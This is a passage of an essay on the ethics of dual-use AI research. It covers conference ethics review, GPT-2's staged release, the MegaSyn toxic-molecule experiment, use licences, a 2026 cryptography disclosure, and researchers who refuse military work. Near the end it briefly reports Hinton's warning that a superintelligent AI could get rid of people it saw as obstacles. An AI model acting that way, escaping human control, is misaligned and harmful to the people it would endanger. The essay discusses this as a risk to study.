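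Later years look similar. NeurIPS confirmed ethical issues in 31 submissions in 2022, and the ethics chairs thought four of them severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reported that reviewers had flagged 502 of 13,321 papers, or 3.77%, down from 4.37% the year before. The organisers saw the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, though it could equally mean that reviewers had become less likely to flag problems. Much of what reviewers flag has little to do with misuse. Of 395 flagged papers in the main track, 76 raised concerns about inappropriate applications or impact, while more raised concerns about bias, privacy or poor evaluation.

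### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) describes it as the result of several years' work. The current version is in the handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the code, researchers should consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to harm, injure or kill people, including by misusing it. They should also disclose whether their approach could help someone commit fraud or impersonate public figures, and put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. These clauses apply to the voice-cloning team far more directly than anything in the ACM code.

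The conference also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule depends on what the authors intend, so a paper on guiding delivery drones would pass even if an army could obviously use the method. The code's firmest ban on a type of research does not cover misuse as such, so dual-use work falls under the softer duties to consider, disclose and mitigate.

Enforcement remains mild. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says ethics review is neither disciplinary nor punitive. The programme committee may reject papers that grossly violate the code, but when it has done so, it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

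The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has adapted the NeurIPS code and narrowed it. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work. But risks from general-purpose methods that others apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside a paper's reasonable scope, and authors need not address them comprehensively.

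The word "unforeseeable" only restates the usual limit on responsibility. "Speculative" goes further, because any misuse that has not yet happened is speculative in some sense. The exemption seems right if it only spares someone who publishes a faster training algorithm from listing every crime that a better model might assist. But a broad reading would also excuse authors from thinking about new kinds of misuse, which they may be the only people able to warn about.

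### Does any of this change research?

Hecht hoped that authors who had to admit harms in paper after paper would eventually choose different projects. The best evidence on whether scrutiny changes research comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with ethics flags, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers, checked the most likely matches by hand and kept 446. For each one, they compared the part the reviewer had criticised with the same part of the later version.

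| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable on the flagged concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors left the criticised methods and procedures unchanged. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after rejection. Three of the 25 authors agreed to interviews. One called peer review an editorial process, and another compared it to a coin flip.

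The 17% figure could be too high as a measure of the flags' effect, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also be too low, because the study could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. Many flags may also have been mistaken, in which case changing nothing was the right response. If ICLR's flags were as unreliable as those at NeurIPS in 2021, about 158 of the 446 papers had no real ethical problem. Even if every change occurred among the other 288, the rate among them would be only 26%. The study also covers every kind of ethics flag and does not give a separate rate for misuse.

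Authors comply much more readily when acceptance depends on it. All eight papers conditionally accepted at NeurIPS in 2021 were eventually accepted. So were six of seven at that year's meeting of NAACL, a conference on language technology, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). The comparison with ICLR is loose, because reviewers already liked these papers and most of the conditions at NAACL concerned data and human subjects. Still, it suggests that a flag has little effect once reviewers can no longer withhold acceptance.

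Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. They also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change their data and experiments. In *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) had already argued that conference rules come too late, and designed a board that reviews projects near their start.

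Timing matters even more for misuse than for most other ethical problems. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before or during review, and many AI researchers release their code and models then too. A fraudster could therefore be using the voice model before an ethics reviewer reads the paper.

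## Withholding or restricting results: GPT-2, MegaSyn and use licences

Researchers who post their work online before conference review decide for themselves how much to release, when and to whom. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers should make these decisions more carefully, let the risk of misuse influence which projects they choose, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.

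The 26 authors, from universities, companies and non-profit groups, listed options for the field to study but did not tell anyone to keep results secret. Experts could assess the risk of some papers before publication. A company could let customers use a model over the internet without giving them a copy, or researchers could share sensitive work only with organisations that had good security. The authors also worried that a company might claim to fear misuse when it really wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, so they thought anyone who adopted such restrictions should give their reasons in public.

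### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI put some of this into practice a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right choice. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 report, helped write the announcement.

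In May the company adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, watch for misuse between releases, and meanwhile share the biggest ones with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

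During these nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied what the model could do. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was less than a third of the one before, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing, but found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

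The evidence on detection was less reassuring. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The gap matters because most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5% of both genuine and machine-written posts. It will catch 9,500 fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine posts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, and admitted that this would also help people evade it.

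### The case against withholding GPT-2

Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued more fully for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He would restrict knowledge of technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but not of those that merely deceive. He argued that deception loses most of its power once people know about it, and that society has survived Photoshop because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Withholding a model also prevents other researchers from checking a result or building on it. Zhang also argued that GPT-2's text was too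 incoherent to be dangerous, but he had looked at the wrong set of samples. According to a correction to the essay, the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

The comparison with Photoshop is too reassuring, because knowing that fakes exist doesn't always protect people from them. A grandmother may know that computers can copy voices and still pay a scammer when she hears what sounds like her grandson crying. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, added that faking was easier than ever and that people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

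The most practical objection was that others could build the model themselves. Jeremy Howard, a researcher whose own work had helped make such models possible, estimated the cost the day after the announcement. The previous GPT had needed eight graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he estimated that renting 80 processors for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with mistakes. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford that, but many of the small groups that might build defences could not. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) also saw value in a couple of months' warning, and he ended up undecided.

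His estimate was good. Later that year two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained their own version for about $50,000 worth of computing and released it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue that many others could do the same, and that large models are the best tool for spotting text that other models have written.

OpenAI argued that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many groups copied it at first and give everyone time to talk. Events partly bore this out. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, none of which had published the full-size version, and teams at Hugging Face and the University of Washington had held back large models of their own. But the delay depended on everyone's cooperation, and it ended when two students who disagreed with it released their own copy.

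The absence of known misuse doesn't show who was right. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, as OpenAI conceded was possible. We should judge the decision by what the company could foresee in February 2019. It could see clearly how the model might cause harm and had good reason to think propagandists and spammers would be interested, and its precaution was temporary. It seems to me that OpenAI reasonably met its duty of care, though that doesn't prove the danger was as great as the publicity implied.

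Five years later, in a retrospective quoted by Willison (2024), Jack Clark wrote that people are bad at predicting how severe the effects of future risks will be, and that this is a big problem when they use those predictions to justify policy in the present.

Releasing a model openly can also raise suspicion about motives. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email, which Willison (2026) quotes, came to light in a lawsuit.

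### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term from that field, and one of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the comparison works.

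They first consider how much publication helps an attacker. It helps little if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other, or if they cannot understand or apply it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to use the work but not to invent it. Who these people are depends on what researchers release. A new idea helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford the computing.

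For defenders, it matters whether they already knew about the danger, how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of it, whether a solution exists, and what it costs to put in place everywhere. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates install the repair on millions of machines. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

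Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often resembles the locks. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The "flaw" was that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Software that detects fake voices might work in principle, but someone would have to monitor private calls. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once their detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch.

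The same factors can favour publication when the defenders are weak and the attackers already have what they need. But a defender like Facebook, which has many AI researchers, would probably have worked out the idea on its own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They offer a framework and examples rather than a count, so the size of that fraction is unknown. They also leave out every benefit unrelated to security, including the benefits of voice cloning for patients.

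They answer the replaceability argument by leaving it out of the decision. A team should choose the policy it would want every other team to follow. Rival teams can then no longer use each other as an excuse, although a team that follows the rule alone still protects no one.

### What to release, and who decides

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about openness to different beliefs about how serious the risks are on each side, whether restrictions work, and whether more dangerous systems are coming. The GPT-2 dispute fits this account well. Zhang mainly doubted the danger, and the Brown students doubted that withholding could work. OpenAI relied heavily on the prospect of more dangerous systems, since it thought the field would eventually need these habits even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Restriction also carries risks, because it can leave control of AI with a few rich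 companies and countries.

They also point out that researchers can decide separately what to release, when, and to whom. The voice-cloning team could publish its paper immediately, give telephone companies six months to prepare before releasing the code, and share the trained model only with clinics.

The best choice depends on what makes the work dangerous. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three sources of danger: finished software that anyone can run, details such as code or model files that a skilled person can use, and attention, which may give criminals a new idea. The remedies can conflict. For example, telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is alarmed about voice cloning, but the same publicity also alerts fraudsters to what is possible.

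Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge several obstacles. Two harmless papers may be dangerous in combination, a field may gradually develop a harmful capability without any single paper going too far, and people who ignore an agreement may benefit from everyone else's restraint. Access is also nearly impossible to withdraw once given. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before releasing the model itself, but someone leaked the model after 12 days, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

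None of this settles who should decide. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and non-profit groups, divides responsibility among three groups. It recommends that researchers disclose more about the likely effects of their work and make such discussion normal. Heads of laboratories should review projects earlier and praise staff who identify harms. Conferences and journals should add likely consequences to their criteria for peer review and review risky papers separately. It is sensible for these duties to overlap, since a laboratory can act before there is anything to leak. But a researcher who ignores the recommendations faces no penalty unless an employer or conference has adopted them.

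### MegaSyn

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, discovered a danger in their own work. They had built MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules for medicines. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the researchers decided to test whether MegaSyn could propose poisons. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that in less than six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They published this finding as a warning but withheld the molecules themselves.

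The company's software predicted that the molecules would be toxic, but the company did not synthesise any of them to check. A would-be poisoner would still need chemical skill, equipment and ingredients, some of which governments control. The experiment shows that software can shorten one stage of a long process, but not that 40,000 new weapons are within anyone's reach, as some alarmed readers seem to have assumed.

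The MegaSyn researchers admitted that in decades of work they had never thought about this kind of misuse. They probably should have, since chemistry is well known to produce poisons as well as medicines, and a competent researcher could reasonably expect someone to misuse it. If a criminal had misused the program before 2022, the researchers would have been negligent at worst, not reckless, because they had not recognised the risk. Once they had seen the results, they could no longer plead ignorance, and neither could anyone who read their paper.

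Publishing the warning was also risky, because it drew attention to the idea. I think the authors were right to publish it anyway. Other companies had similar tools and could not guard them against a danger they had not considered, and the paper was far less useful to a criminal than the list of molecules would have been. The authors also recommended controlled access to such models, which would inconvenience honest chemists somewhat but would not stop their research.

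### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Authors who want to share a model widely can still attach conditions to it. A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets people use and often modify a model but forbids a list of uses, such as deceiving people in order to harm them. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. A user who breaks the terms loses permission to use the model, and its owner can sue. OpenRAIL, one version of the licence, allows free copying and commercial use except for the forbidden purposes. Stability AI used an OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the makers of the language model BLOOM used another.

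These licences spread quickly. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted such a licence by the end of 2023. This figure overstates the number of independent decisions, because everyone who adapts Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions.

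Use licences are hard to enforce. Somebody has to notice the misuse, identify the culprit and pay for a lawsuit, and a university team is unlikely to manage any of these against an anonymous fraudster abroad. Copyright also may not cover a trained model, because it protects human creations and a court might decide that the numbers in the model are the product of a machine. The owner would then have to rely on the licence as a contract, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

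Many programmers object on principle to licences that restrict use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept a licence that limits what people may use a program for. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI likewise requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. Supporters of this rule fear that each author will impose a different list of prohibitions, and that honest users will avoid anything whose terms are vague. For example, a clause on medical advice may worry a hospital's lawyers, while criminals ignore the licence.

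Still, a licence can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, and it gives a website a reason to remove a harmful adaptation. For the voice-cloning team, it would be a poor substitute for restricting access, because the team can foresee that breaching a contract will hardly deter someone already prepared to commit fraud. The licence may improve the team's legal position but do little to meet its duty of care.

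### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a discovery with far wider consequences. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop cryptographic attacks.

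The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer systems are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Both companies moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favour withholding more strongly here than they did for GPT-2. A defence exists but takes years to install, so secrecy gives defenders time to put it in place. Ordinary users lose little by not knowing the method, since the advice would be the same. Anthropic did publish a separate paper on theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms, but the weaknesses were not serious enough for anyone to abandon the algorithms.

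The time may be short, however. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This replaceability argument supports doing the research and warning defenders quickly, but not publishing the method.

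Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and described the dire speculation that spread in the absence of clear information, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Official statements added to the confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected.

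The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) raises the deeper objection that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The NSA, one of the agencies consulted, protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness disclosed to it first may help it attack as well as defend. A researcher in London or Delhi cannot check whether the companies struck the right balance between disclosure and secrecy. The 2018 report called on people who withhold results to explain why, so that others could judge their reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons, but outsiders cannot judge them properly without the facts the companies are withholding.

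## Researchers who withdraw, refuse military work or place responsibility elsewhere

Joseph Redmon came to think that he should stop doing his research, which goes further than restricting access to the results. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he co-created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a free program that finds and labels the objects in an image fast enough to work on live video. Such a detector can help ecologists count zebras or help an army find people from a drone.

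### Redmon leaves computer vision

*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) is a jokey technical report on the third version of an object detector that turns serious near the end. Redmon and Farhadi remarked sarcastically that many of the people doing this research worked at Google and Facebook, so at least nobody would use it to harvest and sell personal information. They were just as sarcastic about the military, the other big funder, and disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Office of Naval Research were funding their work. They concluded that researchers have a responsibility to at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

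They also put all the code online, which is awkward because they could not plead ignorance later. In their defence, earlier versions were already public. But the new one matched a rival detector's accuracy at three times the speed, which made it more useful to anyone who wanted to watch people in real time.

On 20 February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he saw the impact it was having. He had loved the work, but the military uses and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. He made the announcement during an argument about the new NeurIPS rule on broader-impact statements. A doctoral student had suggested that the statements might make some authors reconsider submitting at all. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto asked for an example, and Redmon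 gave himself as one, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns*.

Grosse argued that professional researchers and organisations, not authors, should predict the social effects of research, because this is difficult and needs expertise. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". This was a little unfair, because Grosse wanted somebody to consider the effects, and the British nanoscience experiment suggests that scientists do it badly without help. But specialists can assess only the work that reaches them, and nobody had the job of assessing YOLO before its authors uploaded it. Redmon also didn't need a difficult forecast, because he was reacting to uses he could already see.

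Other researchers accepted his reasons but thought leaving was the wrong response. One said he could have used his standing to raise awareness, and others suggested he stick to medical images. The Decoder correctly predicted that his departure would not hold back AI research. Two months later, Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released YOLOv4, and various groups have released many versions since.

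Redmon's exit therefore probably prevented very little misuse. It makes more sense as a refusal to take part, which the replaceability argument doesn't refute. He also thought nobody would develop facial recognition if enough researchers considered its downsides. One researcher's exit is a poor test of that claim, because it concerns what the field could do together.

Redmon has since returned to research. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) describes his job at the research institute Ai2, where he works on OlmoEarth, a family of AI models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. A paper from the project appeared at the 2026 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's main meeting. In April 2026 he spoke at a workshop on AI and peace at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro. The organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop (2025)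 said that the main machine-learning conferences gave researchers no formal place to discuss the weaponisation of their own work.

Redmon means to help different people in his new job, but the work is still dual-use because armies also want software that interprets images taken from above.

### Surveillance patents and conference sponsors

In 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published in *Nature* the largest study of whether Redmon was right about where computer vision was going. They analysed more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90%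 of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, such as their faces, their behaviour in shops or the inside of their homes. Authors often referred to people as "objects", which made the possible uses harder to see.

CVPR grew enormously over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers does not by itself mean that a larger share led to surveillance. Inventors can cite a paper without relying on it, and many patents never become products. Extracting data about people is also a very broad category, which includes a car detecting pedestrians so it can brake. That breadth matters more than sampling error, which with 100 papers could move the 90% figure by about six points either way.

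In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) identified 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored CVPR or the two other leading computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They searched websites, news and existing databases for links to military or surveillance work, and found them for 44% of the sponsors, or about 206. Roughly 30% of those, or about 60, did not publicly disclose the connection. The 44% figure measures what sponsors do, which may be unrelated to any paper at the conferences. It also counts a large company with one military contract the same as a firm that makes only surveillance cameras.

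The two studies make it difficult for a computer-vision researcher in 2026 to call surveillance unforeseeable, although neither shows that a particular author helped to harm anyone. Whether a given use is misuse is a separate, disputed question. For example, a shop may count its customers with the same detector that a police force uses to track protesters.

### Three collective refusals

Researchers who doubt that one resignation can achieve much have sometimes refused military work as a group. The best-known protest was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen employees resigned.

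The protesters got much of what they wanted. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed other military work, so Google never made the full promise the protesters had sought. Other contractors, notably Palantir, continued the Maven programme. In February 2025, less than seven years after publishing the principles, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance. That December the Pentagon put Google's Gemini model on a new AI platform for its staff.

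In April 2018 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, organised a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a new centre it had opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave the promise within days, and they ended the boycott.

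This succeeded quickly, partly because KAIST said it had never planned such weapons and so did not have to abandon any plan it had acknowledged. The centre stayed open. The agreement included no inspections, so outsiders have since had to rely on the university's word.

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with technological risks, launched a pledge at a conference in Stockholm. More than 2,000 individuals and over 150 organisations promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and asked governments for strong laws against them. The pledge still stands, but governments have not passed the laws the signatories asked for. Garcia and Katirai cite reports that AI-powered drones are carrying out lethal operations in Ukraine. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the pledge in 2018, and in 2025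 he co-wrote the post explaining Google's new principles. The pledge covers only weapons that select and attack people without human control, so the two acts don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest how much a signatory is still free to do.

KAIST's critics had power over the university because it valued its foreign colleagues, and they wanted only one assurance from it. Google's employees had similar power over their employer for a while. The pledge's signatories wanted governments to pass laws but had nothing to withhold from those governments.

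### Implicated without blame

In *The implicated scientist*, written for the workshop where Redmon spoke, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that refusal matters even for researchers who have never worked on weapons. They borrow the idea of an "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg, meaning someone who contributes to a harmful system, or benefits from it, without having started or controlled it. Being implicated does not mean being guilty, and they want researchers to use the idea to find out what they can change.

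These researchers base their case on the AI field's financial and institutional ties to the military. The US Department of Defense has funded AI research since the 1960s. Between 2022 and 2023, the potential value of its AI-related spending, which is not the same as the amount paid out, rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, or 95% of the federal total. They also cite an analysis of the department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023, which concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while enlisting them in military aims. Some calls included training students for the defence workforce among their criteria. Large technology companies contribute about a quarter of the papers at AI conferences and also sell to armies.

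Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia ask researchers to avoid military money where they can and to organise with colleagues. They think tenured professors should do more than students, who risk more. Where military funding is unavoidable, they suggest looking for collective ways to sabotage the work's contribution to military agendas. Sabotage is hard to defend as a general rule, because someone who accepts a grant while planning to undermine it is deceiving the funder. Openly declining the money would usually be better.

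The idea explains why a researcher might owe something without having done anything wrong, but it covers so many people that it gives little guidance on what any of them owes. A taxpayer is implicated in weapons too, and so is a mathematician whose old theorem is used in a detector. We still need foreseeability and the other tests of blame to distinguish that mathematician from someone who designed a targeting system.

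Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also start from the belief that killing a human is always a profound and irreparable harm. Most people who work with democratic militaries could agree and still think that refusing to help would sometimes lead to more deaths. A country under invasion needs weapons, and its enemy will keep using AI even if a few professors stop working on it. Better image recognition might help a soldier notice civilians before firing. Garcia and Katirai note that some scholars even call it irresponsible for armies not to use AI, but think this view treats the technology as more neutral and precise than it is. In its 2025 post, Google said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security.

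This argument is strong where a researcher can see who will use the work and under what rules, but it doesn't make every use by an elected government acceptable. Garcia and Katirai cite reporting that Israel's military used AI to generate lists of people to kill in Gaza, an account the military disputes. The argument also gives almost no support to open publication. A published paper on finding vehicles in drone footage is available to every army, so a researcher who wants to help only democracies has a reason to work for them under contract and keep the method private, much as the physicists did after 1940.

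### What Hinton and Bengio say they owe

Geoffrey Hinton left an American university for Canada in the 1980s, partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding. In 2023 he resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that another researcher would have done the work if he had not.

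Hinton has since separated regret from blame. He says he has no "guilty regret", which he defines as regret for something you knew was wrong when you did it. In December 2024 he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). A year later, he explained in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* that he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks".

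That answers a charge of recklessness but not one of negligence. His defence is still good for his work in the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little and hardly anyone could have predicted what they would become. It is weaker for his later work. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that he had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on, he said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He seems to have foreseen that kind of misuse more than seven years before he left Google.

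His regret has grown, but his view of his own guilt has changed little. In November 2026, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reported his remark about AI and his fear that it could be used to shut down financial systems or cut power supplies. In October, he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

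Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has described his part differently. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied ever saying this. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "You could say I feel lost", and reported that he then said you have to keep going and encourage others to think with you. He was describing an emotional difficulty, but the headline made it sound as if he were judging his career.

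Bengio said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he realised how fast AI would develop, according to Saudi Gazette's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (2023), a reprint of the BBC's report. In a podcast interview in December 2025 he went further and said he should have seen the danger much earlier. This comes closer to admitting negligence than anything Hinton has said, though Bengio did not use the word. Mostly he talks about what to do next. In Time's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that the real question in any situation is what he can do to reduce the risks, and that he intended to move towards technical safety research. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that tries to build safer AI.

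Only some of these fears are about misuse. In 2023 Bengio worried that soldiers, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic" could direct an AI to do something terrible, as RTC 89 FM quoted him, and he opposed giving militaries AI powers. He also worried that people could not stop systems smarter than themselves. Hinton makes the same distinction in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, saying that the short-term risks come mainly from people misusing AI. By November 2026 he was speaking publicly mostly about AI that people could not stop. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that AI had a significant chance of wiping out humanity, and that a superintelligent system could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle.

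If an AI escaped control and caused harm, its makers could not argue that a human criminal had intervened between their work and the harm. Their responsibility would look more like that of the physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hinton could therefore bear much responsibility for helping create that danger and much less for what a fraudster does with a neural network, or the reverse.

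### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, thinks critics hold the wrong people responsible. He argued this in his newsletter, *The Batch*, in June 2024, while opposing a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

Ng distinguishes a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and its applications include blenders, dialysis machines, electric cars and guided bombs, each with its own dangers. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would have to close down or make motors too weak to be useful. Patients would lose their dialysis machines, and bomb makers would look elsewhere for motors. Ng concludes that safety is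 a property of applications, and that rules should fall on whoever applies an AI model.

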